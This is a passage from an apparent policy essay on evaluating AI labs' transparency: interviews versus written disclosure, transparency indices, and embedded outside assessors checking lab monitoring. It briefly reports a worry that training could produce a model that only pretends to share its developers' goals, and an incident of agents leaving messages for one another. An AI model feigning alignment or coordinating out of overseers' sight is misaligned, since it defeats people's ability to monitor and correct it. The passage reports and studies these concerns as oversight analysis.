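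Confusing efficiency with chip supply matters less for Anthropic's argument, and correcting the mistake might even have helped the argument. A lab that has a quarter of its rival's chips and needs four times the computing power for each result can do only a sixteenth as much work. If Liang's estimate had still been accurate in 2025, export controls would have hurt Chinese labs more than the chip shortage alone would suggest.

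RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also reports that Liang "openly acknowledges" the chip embargo as DeepSeek's primary constraint. Someone looking for corroboration could therefore find Anthropic, a respected research institute and two policy analysts apparently in agreement, when all of them were repeating one interview.

### Do interviews let labs avoid formal reports?

Researchers who rely on interviews may make it easier for labs to publish less. A lab that gets credit for an executive's podcast remark has less reason to publish the same information in a document, where it would have to describe its methods and correct its mistakes.

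Kokotajlo and Ball made a related argument in 2024 when they proposed that labs publish safety cases, documents explaining why the lab thinks a particular model will not cause the harms people fear. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo recalled telling colleagues in OpenAI's cafeteria that he worried training might produce a model that only pretended to share its developers' goals. Some took this seriously, some thought they had a solution, and others called it silly. He wanted academics to be able to examine these arguments, but a secondhand account of the conversation doesn't give them enough information to do so.

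Asking labs for written answers can also bring out new information. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers approached 19 developers, and 14 provided reports. Each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Good answers in one round do not guarantee good answers in the next, however. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score later fell from 58 to 40. The Future of Life Institute's survey also brought out new information when five leading companies took part in late 2025, according to the institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

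Ignoring interviews means throwing away evidence. In the same podcast where he argued for written safety cases, Kokotajlo said it was an open secret that OpenAI had no plan for aligning AGI. The closest thing he knew of was a short appendix to a research paper, and he said almost everyone he had talked to expected that approach to fail. Outsiders could read the appendix, but they could not have learned from it how little confidence OpenAI's own staff had in the approach.

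Interviews are most useful where written answers are missing. Axios reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey for the summer 2026 safety index. A researcher who excluded spoken remarks would lose Liang's two interviews and Ghori's account of how xAI uses AI agents, and would have little to replace them.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different tasks. A researcher trying to find out what is true about a lab should use every statement, weighted by its reliability. When grading a lab's openness, however, the researcher should give no credit for a remark until the company has put it in writing, since xAI would otherwise be rated more transparent because of Ghori's indiscretion.

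Researchers can also send the lab the exact quotation, ask whether it is accurate, and publish the answer or the refusal. When Greg Brockman mentioned a new secure sandbox, for example, someone could have asked OpenAI in writing whether the July tests had used it. Kokotajlo and Ball evidently saw no conflict between formal disclosure and personal statements, since they wanted both safety cases and freedom for lab researchers to say in public what they think is happening, in a personal capacity and without revealing trade secrets.

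### Can outside assessors check what staff say?

An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who works inside a lab, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes three sources of information for these assessors: the lab's systems, its documents and its staff. Assessors can interview employees, send them questionnaires, attend meetings and read internal messaging channels. They can therefore ask an engineer how the lab monitors its agents, then check the answer against the logs.

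Assessors can choose whom to interview, while a podcast host depends on the guests who accept, often executives. For example, an assessor at OpenAI in June 2026 could have interviewed the team that had noticed agents leaving messages for one another.

Labs have tried such outside assessments twice. In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The attack had also produced so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

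These assessments show that labs can let outsiders in without obvious harm to their business, but not that assessors would catch a false statement by a senior executive, because neither assessment was designed to test one. Both covered a small part of one company for a few weeks at most.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously and to cover at least three subjects: how a lab monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models have the goals their developers intended. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have the same access as employees who do similar work. The lab would have to give a reason whenever it refused a request.

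The rules on redaction matter most to readers. Labs could remove sensitive information but not findings that were only embarrassing, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's later study of its AI research, which shows why such rules are needed.

Assessments could also make it safer for staff to talk. An agreement that specified in advance what employees may tell assessors would prevent some disputes like the one over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. However, the paper also suggests labs could protect their secrets by supervising the assessors. If a supervisor sat in on interviews, employees would probably be as guarded as they are with a communications officer in the room.

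For now, whether any of this happens depends largely on promises. Amodei has said that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Altman later promised them employee-like access at OpenAI, but only Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support but made no commitments. A researcher should record these statements like any other forecast, with the date and exact words, and check them against the first published report. Illinois requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, but that audit covers compliance with the state's law and need not involve working inside the lab.

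Even an assessor with good access could not check every claim. They could find out how many engineers OpenAI moved to security, but not whether Altman really expects AGI soon or why Anthropic's staff are worried. The public would also have to trust the assessor instead of the employee. Assessors should say in their reports where each finding came from, because a finding from logs is strong corroboration, while one that comes only from conversations with staff just adds more interview statements.
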